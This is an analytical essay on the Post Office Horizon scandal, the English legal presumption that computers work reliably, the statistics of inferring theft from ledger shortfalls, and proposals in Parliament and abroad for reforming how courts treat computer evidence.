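Days after the settlement, Fraser gave his judgment on Horizon's reliability, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), usually called the Horizon Issues judgment. He found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had had lasting effects. He called the original version, used until 2010, "not remotely robust". The online version was slightly better, but until February 2017 it did not justify the confidence the Post Office expressed in it. In *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon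 Judgment* (2019), published by the public inquiry, advisers to the Post Office wrote that it had "lost on virtually every point". The exception was that Fraser accepted the version then in use was relatively robust.

Fraser had no power over criminal convictions. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, used his findings to refer 42 cases to the Court of Appeal. In *Hamilton*, the court quashed 39 of the convictions because the defendants could not have had a fair trial and because the Post Office's conduct made it an affront to justice to prosecute them at all. Misra and Josephine Hamilton were among those cleared. The court upheld the other three convictions because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's figures.

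Appeals were slow. By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions, while Solicitors Journal puts the total number of wrongful convictions at more than 700. A member of the government's Horizon compensation board argued on The Post Office Project, a research group's website, that the Court of Appeal's cautious tests would leave some miscarriages of justice uncorrected. Parliament responded with the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. It quashed convictions for theft, fraud, false accounting and related offences in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for people who had worked in a branch that used Horizon at the time. They did not have to appeal or prove that a bug had affected their branch.

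The Act excluded cases the Court of Appeal had already rejected and prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions. It applied only to convictions, so it did not overturn civil judgments such as the one against Castleton.

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, leads the public inquiry. The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and leaves the question of who was responsible to a later volume. But Williams found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could produce errors. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. A separate police criminal investigation was focused on 15 suspects at the end of November 2026, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

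### The appeals over Capture

Before Horizon, some branches kept their accounts on a program called Capture. *Major milestone in Post Office scandal* (Robinson, 2025) reports that 2,500 branches used it between 1992 and 1999. The consultancy Kroll investigated Capture for the government and found a reasonable likelihood that it could create shortfalls.

Patricia Owen, who managed a branch near Canterbury, denied theft, but a jury convicted her in June 1998. She died in 2003, and the CCRC sent her case to the Court of Appeal in October 2025. Steve Marston, a subpostmaster in Bury, had assumed that his own mistakes caused the unexplained shortfalls and used about £23,000 of his savings to cover them. He pleaded guilty on advice that this might keep him out of prison. When the CCRC referred his case in 2026, it had received 37 applications about convictions from before Horizon. It had turned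 down eight and was still reviewing 25.

The Post Office is opposing both appeals (Robinson, 2026, *Post Office to oppose second Capture scandal case at Court of Appeal*). The Horizon Compensation Advisory Board told the Post Office that its opposition gave the public entirely the wrong impression (*Post Office Objections to Appeals Against Convictions*, 2026). In its reply of 14 May, the Post Office (2026) pointed out that no court had yet examined Capture and said it would review its position once the Court of Appeal had ruled.

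At a hearing later that month, the court required both sides to file their final papers by 2 October. The presiding judge thought the full hearing was unlikely before 2027, according to *Court of Appeal Capture (and APT) directions hearing*, on the news site Post Office Scandal. The court is also due to consider the case of Gareth Snow, whose conviction involved a third Post Office system, used for automatic payments. In November 2026 The Justice Gap, a legal news site, reported that the CCRC had referred a third Capture conviction.

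### Did the presumption cause the convictions?

Many critics blame the presumption that computers work correctly. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office supported the repeal of section 69 and then prosecuted subpostmasters without having to show that Horizon worked. Elkington writes that the repeal in effect reversed the burden of proof. It did not formally do so, since a defendant still had only to raise the issue. But this account explains how a routine prosecution could succeed. The Post Office could produce a Horizon shortfall, and a subpostmaster who could say only "I don't know where the money went" had little to rebut it with. The Post Office had told the Law Commission in 1995 that section 69 might prevent it from proving such cases.

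*Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal site, reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. This is only limited evidence that the presumption had no effect, because a prosecutor has no need to cite a presumption that nobody disputes, and many subpostmasters pleaded guilty before any argument about evidence could arise. Still, the lack of citations makes it hard to distinguish the effect of the legal rule from that of an ordinary belief that computers add up correctly. Computer Weekly reported that the Court of Appeal found that courts had convicted people by treating Horizon's figures as correct and inferring that money was missing. Lawyers and judges could have reasoned that way even without the presumption.

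Two of the cases suggest that the assumption of reliability did not depend on the rule. Castleton lost a civil case, to which section 69 would never have applied. Owen's jury convicted her while section 69 still required proof that a computer was operating properly, even though her solicitors had obtained an expert report in 1997 that identified faults in Capture. The Court of Appeal has yet to decide whether her conviction is unsafe, and one trial cannot show how well section 69 generally worked.

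Elkington argues that proper disclosure could have prevented the convictions without any change to the presumption. Section 3 of the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 already required prosecutors to hand over material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining their case. A log of known errors in the system that produced the main evidence plainly meets that test. The civil cases also support this argument. The Post Office gave up its claim against Wolstenholme once an expert had reported on her system, and it lost the group action once the claimants' experts could study Fujitsu's records.

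This explanation fits Misra's trial better than the presumption does, because her lawyers raised the issue and lacked only the evidence. It leaves out the subpostmasters who paid the alleged debts and never went to court, where no prosecutor owed them disclosure. It also assumes that an organisation will search for faults in a system it believes in, or wants others to believe in. Ismay's report shows how the disclosure duty could discourage such a search, since he gave the need to disclose a review as a reason for caution about commissioning one. The presumption probably made this worse, because a judge who starts by assuming that a computer was working has less reason to order an expensive search for evidence that it was not.

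If section 69 had stayed in force, the Post Office would have had to find somebody to vouch for Horizon in every contested prosecution. That might have stopped some cases, particularly if Fujitsu's staff had been unwilling to sign. But for years after the repeal, they signed standard witness statements for the Post Office saying, in almost the words of section 69, that the computer had been operating properly at all material times. In Misra's case, Jenkins would have been the obvious witness to satisfy the section, and the House of Lords had already decided in *Shephard* that such a witness need not be an independent expert. The old rule would have protected Misra only if the court had also insisted on seeing the error records.

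## Whether a generally reliable system justifies trust in one output

At Seema Misra's trial the prosecutor asked the jury to reason from a robust system to a real shortfall in West Byfleet. The usual case for the presumption takes the same route. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Computers usually work.
2. So this particular output is probably right.
3. When a computer does go wrong, the fault tends to show itself.
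4. Anyone harmed by a fault can point to it.

Computers usually work, but that alone does not make a disputed output probably right. Many faults also stay hidden from the people they harm, so a court cannot safely accept an output just because nobody has managed to find fault with it.

### Computers usually work

Software contains more mistakes than most people would guess. *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 8,000 programs in which professional developers made about one mistake in every ten lines of code. Testing removes most of these, but commercial software still has around 30 faults per thousand lines. The software of the Hercules military transport aircraft had about 23 per thousand, of which one or two could endanger safety. A program such as Horizon has tens of millions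 of lines, according to Marshall and colleagues.

Software can contain many faults and still give the right answer nearly every time. A fault has no effect until some combination of inputs triggers it, and that may almost never happen. Ladkin and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Edward Adams of faults in IBM software running on thousands of large computers. In each of nine products, about a third of the faults were so rare that any one of them would appear on a single machine only once in 5,000 years or more. Adams could detect them only because so many machines were running the same programs.

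Rare faults matter more in a large network. If 12,000 branches run the same program, a fault that would occur once in 5,000 years at any one branch will occur somewhere in the network two or three times a year. Sixty such faults would occur about 144 times a year in total.

Horizon had a high success rate but still produced a great many errors. Fujitsu told the High Court that each week it was clearing more than 10,000 transactions flagged by its checks against the records of banks and other clients. That was roughly 1 in 4,800 of the about 48 million customer transactions the network handled weekly. Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, did not accept that a properly functioning system would produce so many. A flagged transaction did not necessarily leave a branch short, and 99.98% of transactions were not flagged. But a court cannot tell from that percentage how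 to treat a transaction that was.

### From the system to one shortfall

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that 12,000 branches each produce monthly accounts, or 144,000 branch-months a year. In 1 of every 1,000 branch-months, the ledger shows a shortfall although no money is missing. In another 1 of every 1,000, somebody steals money and the ledger correctly shows the loss. Assume for now that nothing else makes the ledger show a shortfall.

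The ledger will show 288 shortfalls in the year, of which 144 are false and 144 are thefts. It is right in 143,856 of the 144,000 branch-months, or 99.9% of the time. Yet an investigator who picks one of the 288 shortfalls has only an even chance of finding a theft, because nearly all of the ledger's correct results come from months with no shortfall, which nobody investigates.

If *f* is the rate of false shortfalls and *t* is the rate of thefts, the proportion of reported shortfalls that are thefts is *t* / (*t* + *f*). That proportion depends on how the two rates compare, not on how small either is.

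| Branch-months with a false shortfall | Branch-months with a theft | How often the ledger is right | Reported shortfalls that are thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.99% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.999% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 50% |

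Making the ledger ten times more accurate raises the proportion from 50% to 91%. If theft also becomes ten times rarer, the proportion falls back to 50%. For any given ledger, a larger share of accusations will be false when staff are more honest. English law sets no percentage for proof beyond reasonable doubt. But if theft occurs in 1 branch-month in 1,000, a juror who wanted to be 95% sure would need false shortfalls to occur in no more than about 1 branch-month in 19,000.

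Real branches also lose money through innocent mistakes, such as giving a customer too much change. If these cause a shortfall in 2 of every 1,000 branch-months, the year's total rises to 576 reports, and only a quarter of them involve theft. The ledger would correctly show missing money in those extra cases, but an accusation of theft would still be wrong.

Other evidence can change the odds. Suppose a subpostmaster has made unexplained bank deposits, and such deposits are nine times as likely after a theft as after a false shortfall. Even odds of theft then become nine to one. A prosecution that rests on the ledger alone has no such evidence to distinguish thefts from errors. A court that presumes the ledger was working in effect sets *f* to zero. This removes the 144 false shortfalls from the calculation and treats every reported shortfall as money that is really missing.

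### What failure-free running can prove

An organisation may offer a long record without known failures as evidence of the true value of *f*. Such a record can put a limit on the failure rate. Suppose that testers run a system *n* times, compare every result with a known answer and find no errors. If the chance of an error on each run is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A failure rate above 3/*n* would therefore produce such a record less than one time in twenty, so statisticians use 3/*n* as an approximate upper bound, at 95% confidence.

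By this rule, 3,000 clean branch-months would put the rate of false shortfalls below about 1 in 1,000. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, half the accusations in the first example were false. Lowering the bound to 1 in 19,000 would take 57,000 clean branch-months. A subpostmaster who has run one branch for ten years without trouble has seen 120 clean branch-months, which rules out only rates above about 1 in 40.

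The bound assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and that runs fail independently of one another. Ladkin and colleagues set out this model, called a Bernoulli process, and warn that somebody must check whether a real system fits it. Horizon would have fitted it badly, because the software changed over the years and some bugs affected only certain kinds of branch or transaction. The Dalmellington bug appears to have affected only "outreach" branches, a small part of the network, so clean accounts from ordinary branches, however many, would have been no evidence of whether it existed.

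A system's error record is also accurate only if somebody recognises every error. Fraser heard evidence that the Dalmellington bug was probably in Horizon from 2010 until its discovery in 2015. A count of months without a known fault during those years would have included months when branch accounts were wrong. Results that nobody complained about are much weaker evidence of reliability than the same number of checked results.

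Even a clean record that meets these conditions gives limited assurance about the long run. Ladkin and colleagues report that a system that has run for a certain number of hours without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for the same number again, assuming the observer started with no particular view about the failure rate. The chance of a failure in the next hour may still be tiny, so a business can sensibly keep using the system. But a court mostly sees outputs that have already led to a dispute, rather than the next output or a random one.

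### Robert Worden's 50,000 bugs

The Post Office's expert in the 2019 trial, Robert Worden, tried to show statistically that bugs could not explain the claimants' shortfalls. Worden was an IT consultant with a doctorate in theoretical particle physics. He calculated that an average of 13,560 branches over 19 years had produced about 3 million monthly accounts. The claimants' branches handled about 165 customer transactions a day, against an average of 439, so he reduced his estimate of their exposure to bugs in proportion.

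He then imagined a bug, similar to one the experts had identified, which had occurred 16 times and cost about £1,000 each time. The chance that it would affect a particular claimant's branch in a particular month was 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million. For bugs of this size to have even a one-in-ten chance of causing a shortfall in that branch and month, Horizon would have to contain 50,000 of them. Worden said the experts had found only a handful, so the claimants could not credibly blame bugs for their losses.

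Worden's figure of 2 in a million is the probability for a branch and month chosen at random, but the disputed months were ones in which Horizon had shown a shortfall. In the invented network, a random branch-month has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a false shortfall, while a reported shortfall has a 1 in 2 chance of being false. Worden calculated the first kind of probability and used it as if it were the second. To judge what had caused a shortfall, he also needed the chance that a random subpostmaster would steal or mislay £1,000 in a random month, which is small too.

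Fraser called the method "wholly flawed". The claimants were not a random sample of subpostmasters, because they had joined the case believing that bugs had affected them. The bugs did not affect branches at random either. One affected only foreign exchange transactions, so it posed little risk to a branch that handled few of them. Worden had also assumed that Fujitsu had found every occurrence of the known bugs. He also cited Horizon's good record in service to support his conclusion, although the trial was meant to establish what that record was.

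The mathematician Jeremy Dawson, in *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, recounts how the claimants' barrister put the sampling problem to Worden. If one person in 500,000 is called Penny Black, a party of 50 people will almost certainly not include one, unless the host has invited only people with that name. Worden agreed that knowing about such a guest list "changes the whole ball game". But he did not accept the comparison, arguing that the claimants had come forward years after their shortfalls and that their coming forward could not have caused Horizon's bugs.

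Dawson answers that evidence for something need not cause it. The chance that two tossed coins both show heads is 25%. If a friend looks at the first coin and reports a head, the chance becomes 50%, although looking at the coin did not change how it landed.

Worden's caution has some merit, since a thief might also blame the computer. But correcting his mistake requires only that Horizon had reported shortfalls in the months the claimants complained about, not that anyone believe them. His own total also easily allows for them to be right. If 1 in 1,000 of the 3 million monthly accounts had contained a false shortfall, there would have been about 3,000 false shortfalls, more than five for each of the 555 claimants.

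Worden also argued that money missing from one place must turn up somewhere else. This suggests a useful check, but he overlooked the suspense account where the Post Office kept surpluses it could not attribute to anyone. After three years, it could credit them to its own profits. Fraser thought this omission alone was serious enough to undermine Worden's evidence on whether bugs had affected branch accounts. The surpluses do not prove that any particular shortfall was false, but an auditor would expect to find them if some of the shortfalls were.

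Fraser said he would have refused to admit evidence from a statistician, because the court needed a technical examination of actual faults. His criticisms of Worden do not require going that far, since a sound analysis could have estimated what share of shortfalls had each possible cause. Ladkin and colleagues explain that once people agree which past incidents were caused by software and which by human error, they can use the two rates to estimate the likely cause of a new one. But such an estimate depends on accurate records, and Fraser considered that Fujitsu regularly recorded user error as a "catch all" unless somebody ruled it out to Fujitsu's satisfaction. Anyone who relied on those records would have underestimated the share caused by software.

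### Whether faults show themselves

The Law Commission took comfort from Colin Tapper's remark that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from wrong data. The Crown Prosecution Service (1995) was more cautious, although it wanted section 69 repealed. In its response to the Commission, it agreed that incorrect data entry was probably the main problem, but added that, in its experience, software faults, hardware faults and tampering were "not without significance".

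Ladkin and colleagues give several examples of faults that were far from obvious, including a design error in the arithmetic of Intel's Pentium processor. A great many people used the chip, but apparently nobody outside Intel noticed the error until a mathematics professor found that a new Pentium machine gave slightly different results from his older computers. The wrong answers looked just like right ones, and he caught the error only because he had other results to compare them with.

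Other faults have come to light only after someone was accused. In 2012, prosecutors charged nurses in Wales with falsifying patient records because of discrepancies with the hospital's computer records. The trial collapsed three years later, when a technician from the system's manufacturer admitted what had caused them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations in August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a bug in its own system that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

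Noticing a fault depends largely on having independent information. Dawson once received a cheque for more than £18,000 from an investment fund that had already paid the same sum into his bank account. He noticed the error because he knew what the fund owed him, but other customers would have seen nothing wrong. A subpostmaster could compare Horizon's figure with a count of the cash, but the count could show only that the two disagreed, not which was wrong.

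### Whether the person harmed can point to the fault

Even specialists can fail to find a software defect. After reports that some Toyota cars had accelerated unintentionally, a NASA team spent several person-years looking for a software defect that could have caused this and found none. Michael Barr, a software engineer working as an expert witness, later found one. Ladkin and colleagues report that it took him about three person-years. Toyota continued to dispute that the defect had caused the incidents. A defendant who must explain one month's accounts has far less time and usually no access to the program.

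Mason adds that defendants struggle to pay for experts, that their lawyers may not know what to ask, and that judges have refused disclosure requests for procedural reasons or because of cost. Marshall and colleagues write that a challenger who does not know which records to request cannot just request all of them, because courts tend to reject such requests as "fishing expeditions".

Even the 555 claimants, who had funding from investors, had trouble getting the records. Marshall and colleagues recount that the Post Office's solicitors first questioned whether Fujitsu's log of known errors existed, its barristers then called the log irrelevant, and the Post Office later argued that it had no power to disclose it. The court ordered disclosure. The Post Office also handed over 218,000 records of individual faults two weeks before the experts were due to exchange their reports.

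A challenger might instead show that the system had failed in a similar way before. Ladkin and colleagues think this undermines any presumption that it was working properly, even without direct evidence of a fault on the day in question. This is fairer to ask of a defendant, but the organisation usually holds the records of earlier failures too.

### The practical case for the presumption

The presumption can be defended on practical grounds, whether or not it is a good guide to probability. Mason, one of its critics, calls it an "expediency mechanism", meaning that it gets evidence before a court more quickly. The UK government points out that computer evidence now appears in many prosecutions for fraud and sexual offences, and in large numbers of driving cases. If Parliament restored section 69 unchanged, the section could apply to every text message, email chain and social media post that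 a prosecutor wanted to use. Nobody disputes most of this material, so proving each time that the computer had worked would cost a great deal and rarely change a verdict.

The Crown Prosecution Service told the Law Commission that complying with section 69 was becoming harder as computer systems developed. Ladkin and colleagues, who reject the presumption, agree that the section was impractical to satisfy. To prove that a complex program always works correctly, its developers would have to use mathematical methods that most of the software industry avoids, and they might still fail. An honest witness could therefore seldom know what section 69 required. After the House of Lords relaxed the section in *Shephard*, the requirement could become a formality, as Fujitsu's standard witness statements later showed.

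The defence is also strong for simple devices with a long history of use. Ladkin and colleagues accept that the presumption may be justified for speedometers, traffic lights and breath-testing machines. Independent agencies generally inspect the mechanisms that stop traffic lights from showing green in conflicting directions. A laboratory can check a breath test against a blood sample, and a police officer can observe whether the driver seems drunk. Testers can also run such a device many times on cases with known answers, as the 3/*n* bound requires. These checks justify more trust than a good reputation would, but they do not cover every use, such as a breath test taken too soon after the driver has vomited.

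Messages between people mostly fall within the defence too, though for a different reason. As Ladkin and colleagues observe, it is hard to imagine a computer error inventing a long, coherent exchange of emails, whereas a faulty formula can easily produce a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. Mason cautions that the software police depend on to extract messages from a phone can also have faults. A court can reasonably accept the messages until somebody says that one is missing or altered.

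The practical case is much weaker when the defendant disputes a figure calculated by a large system and little else shows that a crime took place. No blood test or second witness is available, and the defendant is poorly placed to find any fault. Cost is not a good reason to skip the check either. In the invented network, checking every set of accounts would take 144,000 investigations a year, but prosecutors would need to investigate only the shortfalls they meant to take to court, which could not exceed 288. The Post Office could have used Fujitsu's existing audit data for this.

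## Proposals to change the English rule

A replacement for the English presumption has to let courts admit undisputed text messages easily while still requiring prosecutors to justify a disputed figure from a large system. Since 2020, reformers have proposed four main schemes, which differ in what they require, who must provide it and at what stage of a case.

Two examples show the differences: a breath-test reading that puts a driver over the limit, and a face match. Suppose police take a burglar's face from security camera footage and run it through recognition software, which picks out Daniel from a database of custody photographs. Daniel says he was at home. Under the present rule, the prosecutor can produce the breath reading without any evidence about the machine, and could argue that the match likewise needs no evidence about the software. Mason would reject that argument, because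 he confines the presumption to kinds of instrument that courts already accept as trustworthy.

### Restoring section 69

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have reinstated section 69 and repealed the provision that abolished it (Amendment 61, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*). Section 69 had kept computer evidence out unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly. The law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on the proposal and argued in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that AI and deepfakes made the amendment more important.

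The amendment would have restored a stricter rule than its explanatory note described. According to the note, prosecutors would have to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable. The old section required them to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, and it also applied to defendants' computer records.

The test in section 69 is whether the computer was operating properly. The breath reading would pass easily, because an officer who knew the machine could say that it had worked normally, and after *Shephard* the officer would not need to be an expert. The face match would probably pass too. The software looks for the most similar face in its database, so its operator could truthfully say that it had run as usual even if the burglar's photograph was not there. Section 69 is therefore the wrong test for Daniel's case, because the software can operate properly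 and still match the wrong person.

Restoring the section would therefore give Daniel very little in return for the cost of vouching for every undisputed text message.

### Handing over the records first

In 2020, Marshall and colleagues proposed a two-stage scheme. First, the party relying on a computer discloses records that a competently run system should already have, such as its list of known errors, change logs and audit reports. If the records are missing, or reveal a problem that might matter, that party must then prove that the problem did not affect the evidence. The defendant does not have to guess which records exist, so a court has less reason to dismiss the request as a fishing expedition.

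For the breath test, the prosecutor would produce the machine's calibration and repair history at the first stage. Most of the technical material would be the same for every machine of that model, so prosecutors could prepare it once. If the history showed a repair to the alcohol sensor in the week of the test, the prosecutor would have to prove that the sensor was working properly when the driver used it.

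An error log would help Daniel less, since a match can be wrong without any bug. He would need test results showing how often the software had picked the wrong person from footage of similar quality. The scheme could cover this if the first-stage list included test results for any system that draws inferences.

The Marshall scheme depends on accurate records. A supplier that blamed its users for most errors, as Fujitsu did, would have a log showing few faults in its system. But the second stage gives an organisation a reason to keep proper records and disclose them. Because the Post Office resisted disclosing the log of known errors, it would have had to prove that Horizon's figures were right.

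### Three tiers of scrutiny

PROBabLE Futures proposed three tiers of scrutiny for computer evidence. Tiers would let a court treat a text message differently from the output of a trained model. Prosecutors could work out early what a case will require, and defendants with no technical knowledge would get the tier's protection without having to ask for it.

Sorting systems into tiers is difficult because the right tier can depend on the criterion used. A breath-test machine belongs in a light tier if the criterion is how thoroughly people have checked that type of device, but in a stricter one if the criterion is whether software calculated the result. Daniel's match belongs in the strictest tier under either criterion.

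Lawyers would also argue about the boundaries between tiers. Horizon's calculations followed fixed rules, so a scheme that reserved its strictest tier for AI might have subjected them to less scrutiny than they needed. A sensible scheme would consider both the technology and how much of the case rests on the output.

### Amendment 21

Chakrabarti replaced her first amendment with a narrower one when the bill came back to the Lords on 10 March 2026. Three other peers signed it: Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, Baroness Kidron, and Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice. Parallel Parliament has the full text. Amendment 21 would have abolished the presumption and allowed a court to admit computer evidence in any of three situations:

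- nobody challenges it;
- in the court's view, nobody could reasonably challenge it; or
- the court is "reasonably satisfied" that the evidence is reliable.

It also required rules of court to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge such evidence and to list the factors judges should consider.

Most breath readings would be admissible under the first heading. If a driver disputed the reading but two officers had seen him fall over, the court could admit it under the second or third. The text messages that made section 69 so expensive to apply would rarely need any proof.

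Daniel challenges his match, so the judge would have to be satisfied that it was reliable. Because the amendment refers to the reliability of the evidence, not to whether the computer was working, the judge could ask how often the software picks the wrong man from poor footage. Of the two tests Chakrabarti put to the Lords, only this one would address the real weakness in the case against Daniel.

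The second heading is the weak part because a judge who thinks computers are dependable might decide that Daniel's denial is not a reasonable challenge. He would then again need technical evidence that he cannot get. Kidron saw a similar problem with any procedure the government might adopt. In the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she asked how people could assert their case "without having proper access to the system". The amendment left that question to the rules of court, which could have addressed it by adopting Marshall and colleagues' first-stage disclosure list.

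Amendment 21 would have changed Seema Misra's trial, where the defence contested Horizon's reliability from the start. The judge would have had to decide whether Horizon was reliable before the jury saw its figures. Whether this would have prevented her conviction depends on what evidence the judge asked to see, since Gareth Jenkins was ready to vouch for the system. The amendment would not have helped subpostmasters who did not know enough to object, because their shortfall figures would still have been admitted unchallenged.

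### The call for evidence

The UK government began considering a change on 21 January 2025, when the justice minister Sarah Sackman launched a call for evidence on software in criminal cases. The government asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, how hard it was to rebut, and whether there were enough qualified experts to give evidence about software. It allowed twelve weeks for replies.

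Ministers proposed to reform the rule only for evidence that software generates. Their examples were accounting programs such as Horizon, software that detects fraud or plagiarism, and automatic reports based on what staff enter into handheld devices, such as hospital devices for recording patient care. The last example resembles the records that led to the prosecution of nurses in Wales, which collapsed. Ministers wanted to exclude evidence that a device merely captures, including photographs, video, messages, breathalyser readouts and reports of what police have extracted from a phone.

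Under this division, the present rule would still apply to the driver and the new one to Daniel, although the reform would not cover the footage of the burglar. That is a reasonable result for these two people, but ministers could have better justified the breathalyser exemption by citing the testing that such machines undergo. Makers of other systems would then also have known what they had to do to get an exemption.

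The government promised to publish a summary of the replies. Lord Russell of Liverpool read the Lords parts of the reply from the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales. The society wrote that nobody should assume that computers are operating correctly. It wanted organisations to demonstrate reliability through "assurance, regular review, and disclosure of the technical standards applied". For AI, it asked for further certification against international standards, particularly for systems built abroad.

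Certification would require manufacturers to show that their systems are reliable before any crime or dispute arises. It suits breath-test machines, which do the same job in every police station. It would protect Daniel only if the certifier had tested the software on images like the one in his case. A certificate that only confirmed good engineering practice could make a jury trust the match more than it should.

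### The Lords debates

The House of Lords debated Amendment 61 on 11 February 2026. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), Kidron recalled that ministers from both main parties had rejected similar proposals on two earlier bills. In April 2024 Viscount Camrose said that almost all criminal cases rely to some extent on computer evidence, so a change could impede prosecutors. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch gave much the same answer that December. Kidron replied that the widespread use of computer evidence is a reason to make it answerable to the law.

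Arbuthnot made the broadest case for repeal. He argued that computer evidence is hearsay, but English law does not treat records that a machine makes by itself as hearsay. He also argued that a presumption of reliability is unsustainable because every program has bugs. The existence of bugs is not enough to show this, since a program can contain thousands of faults and still be right nearly every time. His claim that any defence lawyer would now mention Horizon was more convincing. A judge who remembers the scandal may well ask more of a prosecutor than judges did in 2010, but Horizon's failures are not evidence that some other system has failed.

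One peer described people whom shop staff had wrongly accused because facial recognition had matched them to a watch list. The four schemes all operate in court, so none would help someone whom a shop throws out without bringing a case.

Baroness Levitt, the justice minister and a former judge, accepted that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she thought Amendment 61 far too broad. It would cover vehicle licensing printouts, GP medical records and criminal records on the police national computer, and she feared it could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She was more sympathetic to a rule limited to convictions that rest "solely or mainly" on a computer's evidence.

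Such a limit would cover different cases from those in the call for evidence. A drink-driving conviction usually rests mainly on the breath reading, so the driver would get the new protection that ministers proposed in 2025 to deny him. Daniel would get it if the match were the only evidence, but might lose it if a witness also thought she recognised him. Prosecutors could exploit the limit by pointing to other evidence. In a Horizon case, they could have presented a subpostmaster's false accounts as independent evidence of dishonesty.

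Lord Thomas was impatient with the ministry, which had held the replies for nine months. He thought a competent lawyer would have produced an answer by then. Civil courts had quickly issued directions to deal with lawyers who cited cases that AI had made up, he said, and this problem was no harder. Levitt blamed the delay on the amount of legislation going through Parliament. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment but made clear that she expected something from the government at the next stage.

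By the March debate, Levitt had met several of the amendment's supporters. Arbuthnot got the impression that she meant to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run, instead of an Act. He wondered whether that might be right, but asked her to cover the admissibility of computer evidence as well as hearsay. He also asked for matching changes to the civil rules, which would matter to anyone in Lee Castleton's position. Even with these changes, he said, the law would still contain the "absurdity" of presuming computers reliable. Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and wanted a more careful review of the presumption later.

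Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, said the need to remove the presumption was now clear (speech on Parallel Parliament). Chakrabarti had support from both sides of the House and might have won a vote, but she withdrew Amendment 21. She said that the detail of the rules and of new guidance for prosecutors would be decisive, and that she trusted Levitt to continue. The bill became the *Victims and Courts Act 2026* without the amendment.

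### What other countries require

Arbuthnot answered the fear of a standstill by citing a letter Levitt had sent him that day about the law in other countries. By his summary, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires a party to authenticate evidence through a strict statutory process. He said that these countries demand more than England does and that their criminal processes "have not ground to a halt". The law in the three countries only partly supports his account.

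His best example is India, where the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence statute, took effect in July 2024. Under section 63, a party who offers a printout or copy of an electronic record needs a certificate from the person in charge of the device and from an expert. One condition is that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault did not affect the record. This wording derives from section 5 of the English Civil Evidence Act 1968. The certificate must also give a hash value, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The hash value helps to show that a record is authentic, but not that its contents are true. India's courts also have an enormous backlog with many causes, so their experience is little evidence of the burden certificates would impose in England.

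Germany has no general requirement that a computer pass a test before a criminal court can consider its output. Section 261 of its Code of Criminal Procedure leaves judges free to evaluate the evidence. Measuring devices such as speed cameras, however, need official approval and regular calibration. In 1993 the Federal Court of Justice held that a trial court can rely on a standardised measuring procedure of this kind without examining the device, unless there are concrete signs of an error. This is very close to the English presumption, except that the device must first be approved and calibrated. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court added that a driver can in principle obtain measurement data that the authorities hold outside the case file, to look for such signs. The German approach would suit the breath test well, because it combines prior testing with access to data for anyone who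 wants to dispute the result.

French criminal law is more permissive than the letter suggests. Article 427 of the Code of Criminal Procedure allows the parties to prove an offence with any kind of evidence, unless a statute provides otherwise, and the judge decides according to personal conviction. The general rule closest to the letter's description is article 1366 of the Civil Code, which gives an electronic document the same force as paper if its author is identifiable and the way it was made and kept guarantees its integrity. A French criminal judge can reject unreliable computer evidence, but that is a decision about how much weight to give it.

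Canada offers a more useful model than any of these, because it has a presumption and limits it. In 2000 Canada, which the Law Commission had cited as managing without a special regime, added one to its Evidence Act. Section 31.3 presumes the integrity of the system that held an electronic document, unless there is evidence to the contrary, in three situations:

- There is evidence capable of showing that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault did not affect the document's integrity, and there is no other reasonable ground for doubt.
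- The opposing party recorded or stored the document.
- Someone who is not a party recorded or stored it in the ordinary course of business, outside the control of the party now relying on it.

These conditions meet the objections that Paul Boateng raised against section 69 in 1999. A defendant can use the prosecutor's own records without vouching for the prosecutor's computer, and a prosecutor can use a phone company's records without calling its engineers as witnesses. But a prosecutor that relies on its own system, as the Post Office did, must first produce some evidence that the system worked.

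The Canadian threshold is low, and a standard statement from Fujitsu would probably have met it. The presumption also only helps a party satisfy the rule that normally requires an original document, so it concerns whether the system kept the record intact. If the software stored Daniel's match perfectly, the presumption would apply even if he was not the burglar.

This shows that England has options other than keeping the present presumption or requiring proof of reliability in every case, though it does not prove that a stricter rule would have no drawbacks.

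### Changing the procedure rules

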